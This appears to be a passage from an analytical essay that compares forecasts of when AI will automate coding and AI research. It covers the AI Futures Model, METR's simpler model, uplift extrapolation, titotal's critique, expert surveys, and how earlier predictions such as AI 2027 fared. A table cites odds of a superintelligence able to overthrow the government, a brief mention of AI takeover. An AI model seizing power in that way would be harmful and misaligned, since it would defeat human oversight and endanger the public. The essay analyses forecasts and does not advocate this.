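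AI could still progress during six weeks without a large training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers a limit on pretraining in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In Lorica's summary of the argument, such a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

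A waiting period before using a new AI model applies again to each new model, so its effect adds up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During each wait, researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how strong the feedback loop is. If AI contributes less to research than assumed, the delays would be even shorter.

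A limit on computing power would do more, since researchers can't get around it by using last month's model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make models more capable, starting in January 2027. In their example, a company now uses 64%. Under the square-root formula, the cut would roughly halve its rate of discovery. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Earlier milestones, such as agents that can complete a working year's software project, would be delayed less because the cap would have had less time to take effect.

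## Models that forecast the automation of coding

Extending a trend leaves out the feedback loop in which each month's progress changes the pace of the next. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model includes this loop by simulating AI development step by step. The model has 33 parameters, by METR's count. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead each estimate ranges for these parameters. A computer repeatedly picks a value from each range and runs the simulation. If half the runs reach the Automated Coder by January 2029, that is the median date.

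### How the model works

Each run takes as given projections of how many people work on AI research and how much computing power they have. The model tracks ability as effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the best AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Ten times the computing power with methods five times as efficient gives 50 times the effective compute.

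As effective compute grows, agents take over coding tasks, starting with those easiest for them. The share they can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 105%. The actual share can't exceed 100%, but the higher ceiling lets the curve reach 100% at a finite level of ability. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always remain better at some important coding tasks, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. METR calls the choice of 105% somewhat arbitrary.

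Engineers move to the tasks that agents can't do yet, and those tasks limit how much coding gets done. In the model, extra work on automated tasks can make up for a little of the shortage. If agents did half the tasks almost instantly, the standard formula for this kind of substitution, with the model's typical setting, would give 2.8 times as much coding. METR's simpler formula, which allows no substitution, would give twice as much. At 90% automation, the two formulas would give 32 and 10 times as much, respectively.

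More coding lets the company run more experiments, as long as it has the chips. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. Lifland's median estimate is that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times a typical researcher's. The company uses what it learns to make its methods more efficient, which raises effective compute, and agents then take over more tasks. After the Automated Coder arrives, further acceleration comes mainly from improvements in AI's own taste. Since August 2026, the model has also included the time needed to train a new AI with the improved methods, which makes very sudden jumps in ability less likely.

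The model forecasts dates for the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and more capable systems. It leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which would bring the later milestones forward.

### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) requires. Nobody has built an AC, so the forecasters choose a measure that rises with ability, extrapolate it, and estimate the value it will have when the AC arrives. Until August they used only METR's time horizon, though the horizon an AC would need is uncertain and the shape of the growth curve is disputed.

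Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added coding uplift and company revenue in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They give uplift the most weight because its value at the AC is easier to estimate than a time horizon or revenue. In the full model, they set the present uplift and how fast it is growing. These two values, together with an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, determine the whole automation curve, which in turn determines the AC level.

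The forecasters relate the leading AI developer's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, which is about a year's progress. The forecasters expect this growth to slow, and their median estimates of the current rate are five to seven times a year. At six times a year, revenue would grow tenfold in 15 months and a hundredfold in 31.

Revenue is easy to measure and shows what customers will pay for, but it is the least direct of the three measures of coding ability. A company can shift chips from research to serving customers and raise its sales without improving its AI.

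### Extrapolating coding uplift

The forecasters also offer a version of the uplift method simple enough to do by hand. It assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the part that AI adds. The wait is then

waiting time = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives. The doubling time applies to the part that AI adds, which is the uplift minus 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates put the AC in May 2028.

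| Present uplift | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift at the AC | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |

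The target uplift affects the forecast date least. Replacing 20 with 32, the full model's median uplift at the AC, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters much more, especially when it is close to 1. METR's developer study gives a range of 1.04 to 1.2. The uplift in excess of 1 is five times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom, which moves the date by almost a year.

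The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. The part that AI adds (the uplift minus 1) therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually capable for its release date. The forecasters therefore treated the model as if it had been released later, when the long-term trend would have produced one like it. This lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

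If staff always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. However, the two surveys are not very comparable. The September figure is the median for about 30 people who used Claude Code the most, while the later one is a geometric mean from a separate survey. Uplift was 12 in Anthropic's informal polls in October 2026. With a doubling time of 3.5 months from that point, the AC would arrive in January 2027. Few people expect that, so either staff exaggerate a great deal or the last part of the work is much harder to automate.

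I think the second possibility is the main weakness of the method. In METR's formula, an uplift of 20 requires agents to do 95% of the work. If a tenth of an engineer's work consists of decisions that agents can't make, such as how to divide up a large system, uplift can't exceed 10 and the AC never arrives. Uplift could grow as expected until 2028 and then level off.

The full model tends to do the opposite, because its 105% ceiling shortens the doubling time of (uplift − 1) as the AC approaches. Current uplift can't show which tendency is right, because both look nearly exponential while agents are still far from doing everything.

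### The forecasts of August 2026

Each forecaster combined the three methods and then adjusted the result for whatever the model leaves out. The table gives the final forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume no deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
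| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree on how early the AC could come. Their medians are up to 26 months apart, and the dates by which they are 90% confident it will have arrived differ by 40 years. They disagree mostly about how likely the model is to be missing something important.

Kokotajlo's forecast is very close to the model's. All three methods gave nearly the same date with Kokotajlo's estimates, which slightly increased Kokotajlo's confidence. Kokotajlo then moved the date a month earlier after a comparison with the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. At 75%, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

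The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the numbers for all of them and they all use the same projections of computing power and research progress. If those projections are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift estimates.

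Lifland adds time to the new model's forecast to allow for mistakes that nobody has found yet. The model behind AI 2027 predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030, which Lifland now thinks looks more accurate. The adjustment is smaller this time because the new model has had more testing. Lifland also adds a little time because the model assumes that training data will improve in step with training methods, but data could slow progress if AI companies can't generate enough of it artificially.

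Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered its probability of the AC arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One reason was that agents' judgement and trustworthiness may improve more slowly than their technical skill. Weaknesses in these areas have already limited uplift, so the trend partly includes their effect, but they could become the main obstacle once agents are technically good enough. Halstead also had reasons to expect the AC sooner. In early tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and spending on AI was growing faster than in the model's figures, which dated from December 2025.

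In the comments on a forum copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's predictions of when AI will outperform top experts were no closer together than before, although Kokotajlo's median was now less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The two are colleagues who share a model and its evidence and still disagree this much, so outsiders should not expect to settle the question by using the model.

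### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, the forecasters moved their dates much closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the three, previously gave even odds of a SAR before 2029.

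The biggest reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If two-thirds of progress comes from better methods, Cotra's formula implies that researchers work about 4.2 times as fast.

On this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August the same forecasters had found it behind. Their model had not predicted this. Even with Kokotajlo's estimates, fewer than 4% of the August runs showed AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

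They therefore tried several simpler methods, as well as a filtered version of the model:

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
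| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's small model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The table gives two dates where the result depends on an assumption. For research taste, the date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For the speed-up per index point, the December date is based on staff's own reports of their productivity, while the July date assumes that AI made no meaningful difference a year ago. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep the acceleration going without more chips.

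Filtering discards every run that does not match the new evidence. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's estimates, fewer than 400 would remain. In a typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026, which is why the SAR follows so soon. Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model's structure is right and only some of its numbers were wrong. If the structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match the speed-up for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic.

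The result also depends on the other conditions the runs must match. When Lifland and colleagues added the condition that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than this condition allows. But a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is still steep, since the part that AI adds grows from 0.2 to 0.7. If that part kept growing at the same rate, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast as without AI by May 2027. That acceleration should show in benchmark scores, so forecasters will not have to wait for a SAR to check whether the November update was right.

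These methods are not independent evidence either, because most of them use the past year's data from one company. If METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers, is more accurate, AI is adding only about 0.3 to the pace of progress instead of 0.7, and most of the surprise disappears. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They could not reach firm conclusions about why the earlier model had been wrong.

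In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and, without a slowdown, would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This seems to me a better reading of the evidence. A single assessment with a wide margin of error is a reason to move the dates earlier, but hardly a reason for people whose medians were two years apart in August to nearly agree on one calendar year.

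The forecasters also want the forecast to influence policy. The November post calls for an urgent pause or slowdown, and Lifland repeated on 1 December that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible. This aim could bias them towards early dates. But when the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025, it pushed back its dates for full coding automation by three to five years, which suggests that it did not only want to cause alarm.

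### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa at METR built a smaller model in February 2026 to see how much of the AI Futures Model's complexity mattered. It has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. It also does not separate coding from research taste. Its main equation gives the speed at which AI software becomes more efficient:

rate of improvement = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

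*L* is the number of researchers, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, *C* is computing power and *S* is the efficiency of current methods. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power matter, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant research effort, efficiency would double at regular intervals if β were 0, and grow by a fixed amount each year if β were 1. METR uses values of β from 0.3 to 1.

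Labour matters much less here than in Cotra's formula. With α at 0.2, a typical value in METR's range, raising automation from 50% to 90% makes researchers five times as productive but speeds up software progress by only 38%.

The share of automated tasks follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100%. METR assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Further increases by the same factor raise it to 88%, 95%, 98% and then just over 99%. Each increase automates a smaller share of all tasks than the one before, but a similar proportion of the tasks still left to people.

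A simple hand calculation roughly reproduces the result. By METR's estimate, in January 2026 training methods were becoming 5 times as efficient each year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. If AI could then do 37.5% of research tasks, the middle of METR's range, reaching 99% would take about two million times as much effective compute. At 13-fold growth a year, that would take 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. The full model gives a later median, 2032, mainly because it includes a slowdown in the growth of computing power after 2029.

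Much of the reason METR's date is so much later than the AI Futures Project's is that it uses a more demanding milestone. At 99% automation, researchers are a hundred times as productive, whereas Kokotajlo's Automated Coder requires only a twentyfold uplift, which corresponds to 95% automation. By the same rough calculation, AI would reach 95% nearly two years sooner, around the end of 2029. The slower growth in the full model would move that date to about 2030, close to Lifland's August median. METR's figure also covers all AI research, and coding would probably reach 95% before the rest.

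Kwa chose several cautious assumptions, such as no superexponential growth and no full automation. Even so, most runs of the model reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s. A date after 2036 would require both that ideas quickly get harder to find and that automation increases slowly as AI becomes more capable. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will forecast superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This exception is large because the model takes growth in computing power and staff as inputs, so it can't estimate how likely a stall is.

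The parameters are educated guesses, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model. The model can hardly be tested against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

METR's own assessment of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the model. With α at 0.2, AI would have to make researchers 14 times as productive to make software progress 1.7 times as fast, which means automating 93% of their tasks. Even with the largest α that METR allows, AI would have to automate 78%. In January, METR had put the share at 25% to 50%. Either the share has risen extremely fast, or labour matters more than the model assumes, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR guessed. If labour matters more, the feedback loop is stronger and the model's forecast of 2032 is probably too late.

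### The critic titotal's objections

The most detailed criticism of these forecasts concerns their predecessor, the model behind AI 2027. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal argued that it had neither a strong theoretical basis nor support from past data. The model's authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, then replied at length that December in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

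The earlier model extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length a superhuman coder would need. It gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. titotal objected that such a curve becomes infinite on a date that does not depend on the present horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the model's original median, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. This calculation leaves out other effects in the model.

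The forecasters reply that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time. In their view, a doubling gets easier because the AI is more capable, so a less capable AI should start with a longer doubling time. An AI with a horizon of 7.5 minutes would need 5 months for its first doubling, and its horizon would become infinite after 50 months instead of 45. This adjustment makes the curve consistent but provides no evidence for the value of *d*, which strongly affects the forecast date.

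The authors accept that they had not justified the curve well, but they now think it deserved more weight. One of their arguments is that an AI better than any expert would have an infinite horizon. Another is that long tasks depend mostly on a few general skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that learns these skills for a three-month project can use them again on a year-long one. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge, which an AI has to learn one by one.

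Lifland tried to quantify this intuition by estimating how much harder some increases in task length are than others. Comparing hours with weeks implied a *d* of 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. The new model used 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly. Lifland describes these estimates as weak evidence, but says they matter a lot because there is so little other evidence. I find the argument about general skills plausible, but it assumes that AI companies can train those skills well, and records of long projects are scarce.

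titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it did not match the past. Much of this came from a programming error in how the model calculated AI's effect on research speed. Correcting it moved the median date back by nine months. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted past horizons much better and the exponential one fitted worse. The authors call the good fit lucky, since they had not checked it before publishing.

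Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller ones by Lifland and his coauthors. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and his coauthors say such revisions are normal in a young field, and that 30% is still far too high to ignore. Both points are fair, but readers of the original forecast could not have known how much of its early date was due to errors in the model.

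When discussing whether anyone should act on such forecasts, the modelers compare their work to war games about Taiwan, which help governments prepare even though nobody expects them to predict a war exactly. They also point out that people can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is already assuming something about how soon AI will do legal work, even if they never put a number on it. titotal recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The modelers agree, but they think such plans must also allow for early dates.

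The 2026 model resolves some of titotal's objections. Its authors have corrected the known error, and the uplift method depends much less on a curve that becomes infinite. But several curves still fit the same history, as the authors accepted from the start, and many of the model's inputs are still personal estimates. The surprise in November suggests that the ranges around those estimates were too narrow, which supports titotal's doubts about the model's reliability. The surprise does not support later dates, because this time the model forecast slower progress than METR found.

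## What forecasters and experts expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

The models in the previous section rely heavily on personal estimates, and many other forecasts come from people who use no formal model. Their dates for advanced AI range from 2027 to 2050 and later.

### Who gives the dates

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch without human help. These researchers know how AI models work, but publishing research doesn't require skill at forecasting, and their answers depended heavily on the wording. They gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that machines could do the same for every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks,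 so the two dates should be almost the same.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It compares their answers with those of the public and of superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Superforecasters earned those records largely on political questions, where it is often right to assume that little will change. That assumption could mislead them when they forecast a quantity that doubles every few months.

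The panel's best-known date, 2050, also depends on the panel's own opinion, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists would agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work. Someone who expects such AI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. Such answers are easy to misread. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its early account of the panel's results, because of a mistake about one of them. titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 model, published a detailed explanation of the error.

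Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Cotra all work on AI forecasting or AI safety. They follow the evidence closely, but people who expect dangerous AI soon are more likely to choose such work. In 2021, Lifland tried to allow for this by assuming that people in the field lean towards early dates, and his median forecast for AI that matches top experts was 2060. By April 2025, his median was 2031. These forecasters also rely on one another's judgement and on the same METR data, so four similar dates from them are much weaker evidence than four independent ones.

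The heads of AI companies see models before anyone else, but they also raise money based on what those models are expected to do. In 2025 Anthropic predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's Greenblatt gave that about a 6% chance.

Several recent forecasts come from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Changed forecasts like this attract more attention than those of people who looked at the same evidence and kept their dates. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gives the forecast of the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives the forecast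 of Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does.

| Who | When asked | Milestone | Median | Range or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Not listed |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April to May 2026 | 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 | Not listed |
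| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April to May 2026 | Outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 | Experts: 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Not listed |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 | 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Match top experts at everything | Mid-2034 | Not listed |
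| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 35% to 65% for top-expert AI before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Plausibly 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | None given | One in three within a year |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 20% for AI beyond any human expert before 2029 |
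| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | None given |

The panel's dates of 2050 and 2047 assume that the milestone comes before 2100. Christiano's and the AI Futures Project's figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

### How much depends on the milestone

The panel's experts give 2050 as the date for automating every desk job, while the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is only for automating AI research. Mowshowitz lists six things that people try to predict when they discuss AI timelines, from AI gaining a particular ability to AI having a physical effect on the world.

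The gap is much smaller for software. The panel's experts expect 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months, METR's slowest estimate, it would reach eight hours by early 2027. The experts' forecast is therefore about three years later than the trend, and the superforecasters' forecast is only about one year later.

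Two of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is a doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours from there takes only another 1.2 doublings, but their median forecast for that is 2030, which would mean a doubling time of about two and a half years from 2027 on. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, taken "eight hours or more" literally so that it included tasks of several weeks, or not compared the two answers.

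For the automation of AI research, the dates range from 2027 to early 2031, or to 2032 if METR's simple model is included. Small changes in the definition make little difference to the forecast from Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps 26% for the stricter condition that losing all the people would slow research by only about 5%. The range is narrow partly because the table has no date for this milestone from Erdil or the panel's experts.

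The two camps disagree most about how long broad ability will take to follow ability in software and AI research. Cotra expects parity in producing everything AI needs, including chips, power stations and robots, in mid-2032, about two and a half years after parity in AI research. Greenblatt's median for a similar milestone that also includes winning wars is late 2034, nearly four years after parity in research. The panel's experts expect 20 years between AI that can do eight-hour software tasks and professional-level AI in every office. Most of that disagreement doesn't matter for large software projects, unless they require an AI that also understands accounting, warehouses and customers.

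Comparing medians can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. Kokotajlo and Erdil both estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion will take AI beyond any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%, and both agreed that the difference is not huge. Their odds differ by a factor of four or a little more (1 to 1 against 1 to 4), and a few pieces of good evidence could close that gap. But Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median is much later because much of the probability in Erdil's forecast falls after 2029.

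*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts across all questions to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel answered in the spring, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in September and before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The experts might give earlier dates now, but probably not much earlier. Their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale in the nine months before the survey.

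### Different views of the trend

Patel bases the new date mostly on AI's progress in mathematics. In two years AI went from barely managing school competition problems to solving problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Patel thinks AI research will be even easier for AI, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, while an AI company can use any method that makes training cheaper, even if nobody understands why it works. Trying thousands of combinations of existing ideas would therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

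The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good answer for work whose results a company can score quickly. It is less convincing for research that needs a long training run to test each idea, because AI can't try thousands of ideas that way, and even less convincing for deciding what a company's software should do.

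The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's finding that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, but later changed position. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt, twice the usual computing power for experiments would raise the overall pace by 24% with no extra help from AI.

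Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers several times as fast. In the same model, a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

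The two figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's question excludes GPT-5.2's existing contribution. But GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, about when the acceleration at Anthropic began, so the lower figure is still relevant to explaining that acceleration. If OpenAI's researchers are typical, AI has raised the overall pace by only 10% to 12% since then. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly larger, and notes that Google DeepMind caught up on public benchmarks in 2026 with little sign of a comparable speed-up. This seriously challenges forecasts for 2027, because most of them assume METR's estimate of AI's contribution is roughly correct.

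People who accept the same trend can still disagree about how easily agents could split a large project into short tasks. Cotra thinks this approach might work for many projects, but that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Someone who accepts every METR measurement can expect autonomous projects as early as 2027 if they think splitting is easy, or much later if they think it is the hardest part.

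### Cotra's 24 hours

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026. The record was then about five hours, and at the pace since 2019 it would have grown to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra added a few hours because the recent trend might be faster, but also saw a one in five chance that the horizon would be less than about 15 hours.

Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time. The model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With ten months left in the forecast period, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of it. She guessed instead that the task length at which they succeed half the time would exceed 100 hours.

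The November measurements, of about 40 hours, fell between the two forecasts. The January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the March guess is so far too high by a factor of at least 2.5. At the current pace, the horizon would not reach 100 hours until the spring of 2027. The correction therefore looks worse than the forecast it replaced, though the 40 hours come from a different set of tasks and a stronger model could still appear before the end of the year. Forecasters can easily overshoot when they react strongly to one noisy measurement, and the 12-hour reading was very uncertain, as Cotra noted at the time.

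The panel, by contrast, expected slower progress than occurred. All three groups forecast an 80% horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours at the end of 2026, but METR's figure for Mythos Preview reached that range before the survey closed.

### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code. *The Wire* (2026), from the prediction-tracking site AI Forecast Ledger, links his forecast to claims about most of the world's code.

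The forecast that AI would write nine-tenths of code within six months was far too early for code worldwide. When the six months ended in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning about $500 million a year. If every user had paid just $20 a month, that would be about two million people, compared with tens of millions of programmers worldwide. Rival products had users too, but not nearly enough for AI to be writing that much of the world's code.

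The prediction was much more accurate at Anthropic itself. By the second quarter of 2026, the company was producing eight times as much code per engineer as before. If its engineers still wrote as much by hand as they used to, AI must have written seven-eighths of the total, or about 88%, and its share was higher if they wrote less. This calculation doesn't show when the share passed 90%, so it can't establish whether the prediction came true on time.

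The share of code AI writes is also a poor guide to how much work it has taken over. In September 2025, the heaviest users of Claude Code at Anthropic reported working only 1.25 times as fast. AI Forecast Ledger also lists a study, reported by Ars Technica in October 2026, that found coding agents lead to more code but no more finished software, because people can't review the code fast enough. Amodei's prediction could come true everywhere without reducing the need for engineers.

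### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made dozens of dated predictions, which makes it easier to check than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of change with the predicted pace. For example, AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. The valuation reached $500 billion by October, after about six months instead of two, so it grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

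Overall, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. In that scenario, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to late 2027. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimated mid-2028.

The individual results varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, and scores passed 85% only in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the AI 2027 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally shown to readers, which contained an error. The average also depends on how the predictions are combined. Counting every prediction equally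 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while grouping them by category first gives 58% to 66%.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Progress had been fast, but they had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and with them the SWE-bench miss, so part of the increase could come from that change. They also acknowledged clear misses outside the main numbers. The scenario has China merging its AI companies' projects by mid-2026, which had not happened, and AI companies' security was worse than predicted.

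The forecasters say their biggest error was about public attention to AI, though they wonder whether they chose the right survey to measure it. How much AI speeds up AI research matters more here. In August that speed-up was also well behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the starting point. In November Lifland and colleagues put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. This shift took under three months, so it more likely reflects new estimates than a sudden change at the companies. The forecasters graded their own predictions, and for this quantity they had no agreed measurement to grade against.

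### How the medians moved

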